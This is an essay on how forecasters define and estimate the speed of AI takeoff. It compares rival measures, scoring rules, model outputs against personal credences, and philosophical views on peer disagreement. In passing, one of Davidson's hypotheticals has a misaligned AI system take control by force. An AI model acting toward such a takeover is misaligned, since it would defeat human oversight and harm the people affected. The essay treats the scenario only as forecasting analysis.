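# Expert disagreement and personal models in estimating the speed of AI takeoff

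## What takeoff speed means and what a probability about it expresses

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human-level ability to AI far beyond it, along with the change such systems might bring to the world economy. Takeoff speed is how long this takes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes to days), and people have argued since then about which to expect.

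The *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), by the researcher Tom Davidson, lists several reasons why takeoff speed matters for planning. A faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also leaves less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. The technology has less time to spread, so a single company or state is more likely to end up far ahead of everyone else.

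Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so every probability of a fast or slow one is a judgement, and well-informed people's judgements differ widely. Some of the difference is real disagreement about the future, but a fair amount comes from people using "takeoff speed" to mean different things.

### Three ways to measure it

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff speed by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and likewise over eight years before it doubles in two). Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling arrives with no four-year doubling before it. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against a recent rate of about 3%, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve faster world economic growth than anyone alive has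 experienced.

Davidson restates the idea as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow, and doesn't name the range between. By his reckoning, the five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and the four before that, going back to the year 1100, had ratios between 2 and 3. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for ratios above 4 in estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory. He found two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and an earlier one that coincides with the beginning of agriculture. The records for the earlier case are sparse, but a fast takeoff in this sense would still have one or two precedents, though very remote ones.

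Davidson's own preferred measure leaves output aside. In the summary that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, published in 2023, he starts the clock when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops it when AI could do the same for all of them. Most of the words in that definition need unpacking:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts; turning the wrench does not.
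- The percentages weight each task by what people earned doing it in 2020.
- "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" means that there are enough chips to run as many copies as it takes to replace every person doing the task. One brilliant system on one machine would not qualify.

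Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% too low, since a single success such as self-driving cars could account for it, and 50% too high, since by then AI might already have transformed the economy. People earn about half of the world's $100 trillion annual output by working, so at 20%, AI could add about a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion a year.

The third measure is narrower and concerns progress inside an AI company. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, released a model that estimates the time from an "automated coder" to superintelligence. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group defines superintelligence as an AI that,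 at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

These measures cover different periods. Bostrom measured takeoff from the arrival of human-level AI, whereas Davidson measures the period leading up to it, because he thinks the larger disagreement is about the years just before, when AI is below human level but already hugely valuable. A three-year takeoff on Davidson's measure would therefore come before a three-year takeoff on Bostrom's.

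Speed is also different from smoothness, though the two can be confused. Progress with no sudden jumps can still be very quick. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds*, a blog post about Davidson's work, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which you would not want to ski down even though every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away.

### Capability, economic impact and the starting date

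Christiano's measure concerns AI's effect on the economy, while the other two concern what AI is able to do. Davidson calls these impact takeoff and capabilities takeoff. He expects a fast capabilities takeoff to make a fast impact takeoff more likely but not certain, because regulation, caution and a shortage of physical equipment could hold back highly capable systems for decades. In the growth model he uses, if machines and technology stay fixed, even an infinite supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Impact takeoff can also be faster than capabilities takeoff. In Davidson's extreme case, rules keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned system takes control by force, and the impact arrives all at once.

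An invented timeline shows how far the measures can come apart.

| Date | Event in the imagined future |
|---|---|
| January 2030 | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, mostly office work. World output grows 3% a year. |
| January 2035 | One company has an automated coder. |
| January 2036 | Superintelligence exists, with enough chips to automate all cognitive tasks. |
| 2037 to 2040 | Permits, power plants and factories limit its use. Output grows 19% a year and so doubles over the four years. |
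| 2042 | Output doubles within a single year. |

This takeoff lasts one year on the AI Futures Project's measure, which most people would call fast, and six years on Davidson's. On Christiano's it is slow, because the four-year doubling of output ends in 2040, before the one-year doubling in 2042. One forecaster could have given 90% to "fast" and another 90% to "slow", and both could have been right if they were using different measures. If companies had instead put the new systems to work everywhere in 2036, and output had doubled during 2037, the takeoff would be fast on Christiano's measure and its length on the other two would be the same.

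That flip can happen without a dramatic event. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI's share is negligible for a long time and then takes over. To illustrate, suppose the rest of the economy produces 100 units and grows 3% a year, while AI produces 0.1 units and its output multiplies by five every year. Total output then grows by about 3%, 5%, 12% and 44% in the first four years, or 75% altogether, and by 145% in the fifth. The economy doubles in one year without having doubled over the previous four, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

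The example also shows why economic output gives little early warning of takeoff. AI's output grows twenty-five-fold in the first two years, but a reader of the economic statistics would have noticed little. Davidson calls economic measures lagging indicators for this reason and mainly uses capability measures himself, though nobody has a straightforward way to measure what percentage of cognitive tasks AI can do.

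Speed is also separate from the starting date, which people in the field call "timelines". Takeoff could begin next year and take a decade, or begin in 2050 and take a month. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for an early start and a slow takeoff. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything people can do with their minds. When the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April 2026, Kokotajlo, by then one of its authors, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 but made only minor changes to his assumptions about what follows it.

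When AGI arrives and how fast takeoff goes are separate questions, but the answers are related. In Davidson's model, if AGI is easy to build, it arrives sooner and takeoff is faster, because less extra computing power separates AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that can automate 100%. But for a given amount of computing power needed for AGI, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because weaker systems have done less to speed up the research along the way.

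In lectures in November 2026, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said that much faster gains in capability were likely within a year or two. This claim about capability and dates does not by itself settle whether takeoff will be slow by his 2018 definition, but it does make that definition harder to meet. For output to double over the four years from the start of 2027, growth would have to jump to 19% a year almost at once. The blogger thezvi, surveying that month's revised forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asked what event people were estimating the time until, and complained that different people were talking about different things.

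### What the number means

A forecaster who says "10%" is reporting a credence, which is her degree of belief in a claim expressed as a probability. On one interpretation, she should be indifferent between the two sides of a bet that costs $1 and pays $10 if the claim is true. On another, about one in ten of all the claims to which she gives 10% should come true. The 10% describes her state of information rather than a frequency of takeoffs, since there will be at most one. Someone who knows different things, or weighs the same things differently, can hold another figure without either of them having made an arithmetic mistake.

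A credence needs an exact claim, which includes the conditions it assumes as well as the measure of speed. A forecaster who gives 10% to a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense need not give 90% to a slow one, since world output may never double in a year. Davidson's simulation results assume that full automation arrives by 2100. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The project conceded that it had not been clear about this before, and that some of its forecasters had not been using the assumption given in their published notes.

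Two people with the same beliefs can appear to disagree if one reports a probability that assumes governments won't intervene and the other doesn't. Suppose both give a 50% chance to a takeoff of under a year if governments don't intervene, and a 40% chance to intervention, which both think would rule out so short a takeoff. The first reports the conditional probability, 50%, and the second reports the overall probability, 0.6 × 50% = 30%.

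### Grading a forecast

Once an event has happened or failed to happen, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a grade. The best known is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its simplest form it is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 10% and a forecast of 50%:

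- If the event happens, 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and 50% scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.
- If it does not happen, 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and 50% scores (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25.

Squaring the error gives a forecaster a reason to report what she actually believes. Suppose her real credence is p and she reports q. The score she should expect is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Shading the number toward caution or exaggeration therefore worsens the score she should expect.

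A single score is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Even if 10% was the sensible credence, the event happens one time in ten, and then the person who said 50% looks much wiser. The difference shows up over many questions. If ten of a hundred such events occur, the forecaster who said 10% every time averages a score of 0.09, against 0.25 for the one who said 50%. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback daily.

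Nobody can yet score forecasts of takeoff speed. As of November 2026, none of the three measures has run from its start to its end, so there is no outcome to put into the scoring formula. Even when there is an outcome, there will be only one, which is too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. Someone would also have to decide whether and when AI had passed 20% of cognitive tasks. The score would come after the decisions that the forecast was supposed to inform.

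People do have indirect evidence. Forecasters have records on elections, wars and AI benchmarks, and some have graded their own AI scenarios against events. The AI Futures Project did so in August 2026 and judged that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They had not expected this, and they now thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

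So the result of such a check can change within three months, depending partly on which quantity is used. The check also tests only forecasts of progress up to the automated coder. A person may have predicted that progress very well and still have no idea whether the step from there to superintelligence takes four months or fourteen years. A good record is a reason to take someone seriously, but how strong a reason is a matter of judgement.

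Suppose a forecaster has to give the probability that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year. Her own reasoning, based on the arguments and evidence, leads her to 10%. Several people she respects, who have studied the question at least as long as she has, say 50%. She has checked that they mean the same milestones and assume the same conditions. Nobody has a track record of forecasting takeoffs that she could use to decide whom to trust, so she has to decide without one whether to answer 10%, 50%, or something in between.

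## Three different numbers a forecaster can report

The forecaster who reached 10% by her own reasoning, and then heard 50% from people she respects, has more than one number she could report. Suppose she began with a spreadsheet. It takes a dozen inputs, such as how much faster research goes once AI writes all the code, and returns the probability that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year. With her inputs it returns 6%. She thinks the spreadsheet leaves out some things that would speed takeoff up, and after weighing those and everything else she knows about AI, she puts the chance at 10%. Then she takes account of the people who say 50% and settles on 20%. (She might have moved further, or not at all. The 20% is only there to complete the example.)

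- The 6% is a model output, the probability that an explicit model gives for a stated set of inputs. Nobody has to believe it. A colleague who thinks the spreadsheet is worthless can type in the same inputs and get the same 6%.
- The 10% is her independent impression, the credence she would hold from the arguments and evidence alone, ignoring what other people conclude.
- The 20% is her all-things-considered view, the credence she holds after counting everything, including the chance that her model is wrong and the opinions of other people.

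An independent impression takes into account other people's arguments but not their conclusions. If a colleague convinces a forecaster that AI could also speed up the building of chip factories, her independent impression goes up. If he tells her only that his number is 50%, her independent impression stays at 10%, and only her all-things-considered view might change. The two are hard to separate in practice, because most of what a person believes about AI comes from years of talking to others in the field, and few people remember which of those beliefs they heard arguments for. Writing down one's own number before asking for anyone else's helps a little.

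A model's output can differ from forecasters' beliefs even when those forecasters supply some of its inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put predictions from a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity into the research group Epoch's model of when AI will transform the world. The model produced earlier dates than the same forecasters gave when surveyed directly. The forecasters weren't contradicting themselves, because they had predicted some of the model's inputs but had never endorsed the model.

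### Inside views and outside views

Many people who forecast AI would call the 10% her "inside view", but the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who made the phrase well known, meant something else by it. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (1993), he and Dan Lovallo contrasted two ways of predicting how a project will go. Someone taking the inside view looks at the details of the case, while someone taking the outside view ignores them and looks at how similar cases turned out, which gives a base rate. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of a team designing an academic curriculum. If the team has ten chapters to write and expects to finish one a month, the inside view gives ten months, but if similar teams have usually taken four years, the outside view gives four years. A forecaster can do both calculations without asking for anyone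 else's opinion.

AI forecasters now often use "inside view" to mean a person's own opinion before any deference, and "outside view" to mean what everyone else thinks. Kahneman's distinction is different. A forecaster who counts past accelerations in economic growth is taking Kahneman's outside view, but the result is part of her independent impression because she did the counting herself. A forecaster who adopts a friend's estimate is deferring, even if the friend got it from a detailed simulation of AI research.

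By 2021, "outside view" and "inside view" had taken on more meanings. In a post called *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo listed the things he had heard people describe as an outside view, including base rates, extrapolated trends, averages of several methods, corrections for a suspected bias, expert surveys, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. His list for "inside view" included having any model at all and deferring to a few trusted people, so deference could count as either view, depending on how many people one deferred to. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines was on both lists. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" still involved a class of similar cases.

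Kokotajlo's main complaint was that the loose usage makes bad reasoning look credible. Studies had found that base rates improve forecasts in some circumstances, and people were claiming the same benefit for methods the studies had never tested. Someone who says that a fast takeoff is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may just find the idea weird. He asked people to drop both phrases and say what they were doing instead. One replacement he suggested was "independent impression".

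Some readers thought this went too far. One replied that people usually make clear which kind of outside view they are taking, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, predicted that people would relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting", the technical name for using base rates. He proposed that if the new case differs from the old cases more than the old cases differ from each other, the forecaster is drawing an analogy, which shouldn't be treated as a base rate.

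Takeoff does badly on Yudkowsky's test because the two prehistoric accelerations Kokotajlo found were both in early farming economies, which resembled each other far more than either would resemble an economy run by AI. Kokotajlo's post opens with someone telling him that, since nobody has seen an AGI takeoff, people have to use the outside view to understand one. He thought this was backwards, because base rates would be much more useful if there had been many takeoffs to count.

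### What a model's probability refers to

Better labels don't guarantee that there is a definite number behind them, and *What's this probability you're reporting?* argues that often there isn't. In its example, someone gives 90% to a claim, is told that this is very confident for a person who might be wrong, and answers that she was only reporting her inside view according to her models. Her answer is hard to make sense of once one asks what kind of model she means.

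A forecaster's model might be deterministic, meaning that it gives a single outcome for each set of inputs. Such a model contains no probabilities, so the forecaster has no probability from the model to report. For example, if an engineer calculates that a bridge will stand and then says that a collapse is "unlikely", the doubt is about whether the calculation covers everything relevant.

Or the model might be stochastic, meaning that it includes chance, like models of a national economy with random shocks. Such a model does give exact probabilities, but they normally describe randomness in the thing being modelled rather than her own uncertainty. For example, a model of a fair coin gives heads a 50% probability even if she is unsure that the coin is fair.

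The third number is the average result of an ensemble, a collection of models. If nine models out of ten predict the event and the forecaster weights them equally, she gets 90%. The result depends on which models she chooses and how she weights them. If she includes every model she finds credible and weights each by how credible she finds it, the average will be very close to her overall credence. If she chooses the models or weights in some other way, a listener can learn little from the 90% until she explains how.

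According to the essay, a credence has none of these problems, and there is a large body of theory about how to bet on it, combine it with other people's and revise it. The essay says other kinds of number could be useful to people with limited time and information, but that anyone who reports one should explain what it is.

This objection is fair against a bare "my inside view is 90%", but it has less force against a published model. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model is an ensemble of sorts. Each set of parameters produces one future. The project runs the model many times, drawing the parameters from ranges that reflect a forecaster's uncertainty, and counts the share of runs in which an event happens. The equations and ranges are on the project's website, so the resulting percentage is a definite fact about a calculation, though it may not be anyone's credence.

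A commenter on the essay offered a simpler defence, which is that a forecaster's inside-view estimate of an event E means the probability of E given that her model is correct, or P(E | model is correct). Even a deterministic model can yield such a probability, the commenter said, because she may be unsure about the observations she feeds into it.

The person who answered him partly conceded the point. Suppose a forecaster's model predicts E whenever some quantity A is above a threshold, and she gives 50% to A being above it. Then P(E) given the model is 50%. But that 50% is the credence she already had about A, and the model only carries it over to E. The person answering was therefore reluctant to call it the model's probability.

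That seems right as a description of where the uncertainty comes from, and it applies to the AI Futures Project's parameter ranges too. It doesn't make the conditional probability any less useful. A bigger difficulty is the phrase "model is correct". Every model leaves something out, so taken literally the condition is false, and a probability that holds only under a false condition is no help to anyone. She has to mean something looser, such as "nothing that the model leaves out would change its answer much". Call this looser condition M. The formula of total probability then connects the model output to her credence:

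P(E) = P(M) × P(E | M) + P(not M) × P(E | not M)

Suppose that the model output is 26%, that she trusts the model at 0.6, and that she would say 36% if she knew the model was wrong. Then

P(E) = 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.156 + 0.144 = 0.30

and she should report 30%.

Distrust of a model can raise or lower a forecaster's answer, depending on what she would say on learning that the model was wrong. If she would say 10%, the same trust of 0.6 gives 0.6 × 26% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 20%. A listener who hears only "26%" and "30%" can't work out how much she trusts the model, because trust of 0.8 with 46% if the model is wrong gives 30%, and so does trust of 0.2 with 31%.

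The reader's defence works for model outputs, but it doesn't describe an independent impression, which already allows for the model being wrong. An independent impression doesn't need the defence, because it is a credence that leaves out only other people's conclusions, and the forecaster could have bet on it before she heard them.

### How 26% became 30%

I gave weights of 0.6 and 36% above only for illustration, but a forecaster did publish the other two numbers.

 

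In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's post introducing the December model, the forecaster Eli Lifland reported the model's output with his inputs and then what he himself believed.

The model's takeoff forecasts depend heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the research, better taste makes each experiment more valuable, while new ideas get steadily harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of the speed of research takes less time than the last. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings take about 17 months. With a ratio of 1.2 instead of 0.7, they take about 45 months. With Lifland's median inputs and only taste improving, the ratio is 1.2. It falls below 1 in 38% of the runs.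 The full model also includes a growing supply of chips, which shortens the slower takeoffs.

The table below shows how Lifland changed the model's figures. The lower two rows follow from his published figures of 43% and 60% for a takeoff of under three years.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model output with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's all-things-considered view |
|---|---|---|
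| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Over 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

The change to the first row is small, but together the changes move his median from more than three years to less than three.

He gave two main reasons. The model covers only software research, so it leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to speed up than software, though he thought they might make a substantial difference within a year. The model also doesn't account for companies moving to research that needs less computing power, which they might do once they had vast amounts of AI labour. He made the larger change at three years because AI's effect on hardware could bring superintelligence within that time even if better research taste alone did not.

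If Lifland gave the model a 0.6 chance of being right, then by the total-probability formula he would have to give about 86% to a takeoff of under three years in the case where the model was wrong to get from 43% to 60%. Someone who only suspected unknown errors would have no reason to go that high, but Lifland thought he knew in which direction the model was wrong. He expected unknown errors to point toward a slower takeoff, on balance, but judged that the reasons to expect a faster one were stronger.

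He adjusted the same model's timelines the other way, moving his median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. He gave more weight to unknown errors and suspected that a shortage of training data would slow progress more than it did in the model. He could also draw on experience with the project's earlier model, built for *AI 2027*. That model's date for a similar milestone was December 2028, while his own median was 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. However, he was comparing 2030 with a newer model's results, not with events, and the project's dates moved earlier again in 2026.

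Kokotajlo's adjustments went in the same directions. For takeoff speed, he started from the model's output with his own inputs and moved some probability from the slow end to the fast end. He said he had "just eyeballed" the resulting distribution. He considered the model the best available, but he trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines because few people have studied takeoff and they understand it poorly. He also doubted the model's result that an earlier automated coder tends to mean a faster takeoff. He reasoned that if the automated coder comes late, companies will already have accumulated enormous amounts of computing power, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

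Kokotajlo's intuition about timelines conflicted with the model. He thought his intuition was probably wrong, so he mostly followed the model and added a year for caution, which moved his median for the automated coder from 2029 to 2030. He still gave his intuition some weight because it had served him well over the previous decade.

Both men called their final numbers all-things-considered views, but nearly all the reasons they gave for changing the takeoff figures concern the model. Neither said he changed his number because other people's estimates differed. Kokotajlo came closest when he remarked that his thoughts on takeoff were similar to Lifland's. The post gives only the main reasons and refers to a supplement for every adjustment Lifland considered, so he may have made some small allowance for other opinions. But the AI Futures Project also explained that it would not simply trust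 the experts because they disagree with each other and, in its view, most have not thought deeply about when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo did want to know whether serious experts took AGI seriously, but he treated this as a check to make before using a detailed model at all.

Judging by the stated reasons, 26% is a model output and 30% is Lifland's independent impression. If he gives no weight to other people's estimates of takeoff speed, 30% is also his all-things-considered view. Either way, we can't infer from the four-point gap how far he would move if he heard that someone he respects says 10% or 70%.

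### The dispute over adjusting a model by judgement

Some critics would prefer forecasters not to make such adjustments. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, objecting that the model had very little empirical validation and that the forecasters who built it had overridden data with their own judgement. The model estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, not the speed of takeoff, but the same argument applies to takeoff estimates.

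Much of the argument was about "time horizons", the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete. METR had found that the horizon was doubling at a roughly steady rate. *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to each doubling coming faster than the last, even without AI helping with the research. Titotal saw no empirical support for this. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, answered that extending the horizon from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than extending it from one day to ten. He was reasoning about the skills such tasks must require, and nobody had data on horizons that long.

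The other example was RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The authors fitted an S-shaped curve to AI systems' past scores but used their own judgement to forecast when the scores would reach the top. Titotal thought they should have used the curve. Lifland pointed out that one version of the fit levelled off at 0.5, although people had already written solutions that scored 1.0. He was clearly right on this point, because a curve that levels off at half of a score people have already achieved needs correcting, and choosing not to correct it would also be a judgement.

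But titotal was right that readers couldn't easily tell which parts of the forecast came from data and which from judgement. Lifland agreed that the authors should have made clear that they had adjusted the RE-Bench forecasts. He also agreed that a graph they had posted on social media didn't represent the model's typical results. The project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but did not accept that they overturned its main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

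A reader of the exchange made a criticism that may be more damaging. If authors choose the curve and set the parameters so that the result feels right, the reader argued, they might as well draw the graph by hand. The reader was willing to give weight to the intuitions of people with good records, but considered them a very different kind of evidence from a trend that can be extended without anyone's judgment. Lifland said that he had tried not to tune the parameters to fit his beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent. The model also influenced beliefs, since Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 largely because of it. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the authors had used the takeoff forecast to help space the milestones in the *AI 2027* story. Otherwise, he said, the timelines and takeoff forecasts were mainly a way to explain their reasoning.

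If a forecaster believes the probability is 30% and sets her model's inputs so that it returns about 30%, the model is useful as an explanation of her reasoning, but its agreement gives her no reason to be more confident. Someone who hears both numbers has likewise learned only her opinion, with no independent evidence for it.

Judgement applied after the model has run is easier to remove than judgement inside it, as long as the forecaster publishes the numbers from before and after the adjustment. Lifland published both in December 2025, so a reader who thinks he overrated the effect of chip production can go back to 26%. But Lifland's opinions had already shaped the 26%, because according to the project, only some of the parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. A reader who disagrees with those guesses can still change them on the project's website and see how the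 output changes.

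## Whether disagreement is a reason to change one's estimate

Whether Lifland and Kokotajlo should also have moved toward other people's estimates is a question about what philosophers call peer disagreement. A person's epistemic peer is someone she judged as likely as herself to be right on the question before learning that they disagreed.

All sides in this dispute recommend listening to arguments. Suppose one forecaster estimates 10% and a colleague estimates 50%, and each has heard all of the other's arguments without being convinced. Philosophers disagree about how much the colleague's continued disagreement should, by itself, change the first forecaster's estimate.

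### The equal weight argument

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who agree on a 20% tip and split a restaurant bill evenly. One of them works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have divided many bills before, and when they differed, each was right half the time. Neither is more tired than the other, or less sure of the answer than usual. Christensen thinks the first friend should now treat $43 and $45 as about equally likely.

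The argument has three steps:

1. Before she heard the other answer, she thought that if the two of them disagreed, each would be equally likely to be right.
2. The disagreement gives her no independent reason to favour herself. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the calculation in dispute, so "it's $43, so he must be wrong" doesn't count.
3. She should therefore still think them equally likely to be right, and move to about the middle.

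Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this the equal weight view and defends the second step with a horse-racing example. Two friends who think they are equally good judges watch a long series of close finishes and never learn the official results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she should expect to have been right about 70 times and her friend about 30, and should conclude that she is the better judge. Elga considers it absurd that she could discover this without checking a single result.

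She might reply that she can follow her own reasoning and see that it works. Christensen answers that when she said in advance that they would be equally likely to be wrong, she already expected to find her own reasoning convincing, so finding it convincing now gives her no new evidence. He compares the friends to two watches of the same make, equally reliable so far, that show 4:10 and 4:20. A person has no reason to trust one watch more just because she is wearing it.

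The third step needs a separate argument, because someone could accept that she should change her estimate and still change it only slightly. Christensen imagines a doctor who gives 65% to one diagnosis while a colleague gives 65% to the other. If the colleague has been slightly more reliable in the past, the doctor should treat the patient for the colleague's diagnosis, which means moving more than halfway toward the colleague's view. It would be strange to move that far toward someone slightly better and hardly at all toward someone just as good.

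The view allows people to dismiss absurd answers. If the friend says that each person owes $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen and Elga both let the first diner dismiss it. Elga's reason is that, before doing the sum, she would have expected to be the one who was right if they disagreed and her friend's answer struck her as insane. Christensen points out that she has checked her answer against the total, which is far safer than mental arithmetic, and that her friend evidently hasn't.

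Confidence alone doesn't justify dismissing a disagreement, as another of Christensen's examples shows. A woman is almost certain that her friend's ticket has lost a million-ticket lottery. To check, they each add up three numbers printed on the ticket, and she finds that it lost while her friend finds that it won. She should become much less certain, because her friend is no more likely than she is to have made a mistake in adding.

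### Whether the steps hold for takeoff speed

The diners can count how often each of them has been right. Nobody can do this for takeoff, so a forecaster has to judge whether a colleague is her peer on other grounds, usually intelligence, knowledge of the subject and results on other questions.

Elga thinks that people who disagree on complicated questions will often have reason not to count each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and whether rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. Even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann therefore expects Beth to get it wrong, so she doesn't count Beth as a peer on this question, however clever and well informed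 Beth is. Elga uses this to answer the objection that the equal weight view would make people give up all their controversial opinions.

One could object that Ann should treat all the related issues as one large disagreement instead of assuming she is right about them. Elga replies that if Ann sets aside her views on all of these issues, she has so little left to judge Beth by that there is no fact about how reliable she would consider Beth. The equal weight view then doesn't determine how Ann should respond to the disagreement.

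Takeoff speed also belongs to a cluster of related questions. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff usually has opinions on how much AI research depends on computing power, how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and whether past economic growth is a guide. She may think that someone who says 50% is wrong about all of these. But many takeoff forecasters agree on more than Ann and Beth do. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for instance, use the same model, and two people who accept its structure can differ over only one or two inputs. Elga says that when a disagreement is this limited, people may well be peers and should give each other's views significant weight. He also thinks his view requires much more deference than most people show.

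If forecasters follow Elga's reasoning and judge each other's reliability by agreement on the related questions, each camp will count mostly its own members as peers. Elga accepts that in practice people will defer most to those with similar views. This is harder to accept about takeoff than about abortion, because forecasters in the same camp may have learned their views on the related questions from each other.

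The second step requires an independent reason to favour one's own estimate, and a takeoff forecaster can often find one. The colleague she disagrees with may own shares in an AI company, or may not have worked through the model. But he can probably say something similar about her, and she has to count his reasons as well as her own.

The restaurant analogy is weakest at the third step, because one of the two diners may have exactly the right answer, while 10% and 50% are both estimates under uncertainty. Elga says that his view doesn't in general amount to averaging two people's probabilities. Under the general form of his view, the forecaster should set aside her reasoning about takeoff and ask how probable such a claim would be if she said 10% and her colleague said 50%. If she thinks that about three in ten such claims would turn out true, she should say 30%, which happens to be the midpoint,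 but if she thinks it would be two in ten, she should say 20%.

### Whether it matters who reasoned well

The equal weight view ignores which of the two people reasoned correctly. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that this matters most. If two people have the same evidence and one has judged it correctly, that person may keep her view, and the other should change his because the evidence never supported it. Elga calls this the right-reasons view.

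Kelly thinks that calling the two perfectly symmetrical begs the question. They were symmetrical before they looked at the evidence, but then one of them misjudged it. She can believe that he misjudged it this time and still regard him as her equal, just as a chess player can beat someone of equal skill.

Kelly also argues that actual disagreement has no special importance. Philosophers have long disagreed about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between one box and two. Kelly imagines a world with exactly the same arguments in which, by chance, everybody who has studied the puzzle chooses one box. He says a student in that world shouldn't be more confident in that choice than a student in ours, because she can work out that equally able people might have chosen two boxes. He thinks she should worry about the strength of the arguments for two boxes, whether or not anyone accepts them.

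Christensen replies that everybody knows they could be wrong, but actual disagreement makes it more likely that they are. If seventeen people at the table, all experts at mental arithmetic, say $45, an ordinary diner who stays just as confident of $43 is irrational, even if $43 is correct. Or suppose a doctor who has just calculated a dose learns that someone had earlier given her a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. She has to get the dose checked, even if she is in the 1% who don't make mistakes.

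Kelly largely came to accept this. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), he still rejects the equal weight view but says that a peer's opinion normally counts for something. He describes a mathematician who proves a conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, each of whom independently calls it unsound. The proof is correct, but she should become less confident, because she can't be certain that they are all wrong and she is right.

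Kelly's new position is the total evidence view, on which what a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and what the disagreement suggests about how well people have judged it. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, one person says 20%, and her peer misreads the evidence and says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly thinks they should end up somewhere between 20% and 50%, because the evidence still favours the lower number. He also considers two people who say 70% and 90% when the evidence supports only 30%. Splitting the difference would put them both at 80%, and he doubts that sharing their estimates can make such a badly supported belief reasonable.

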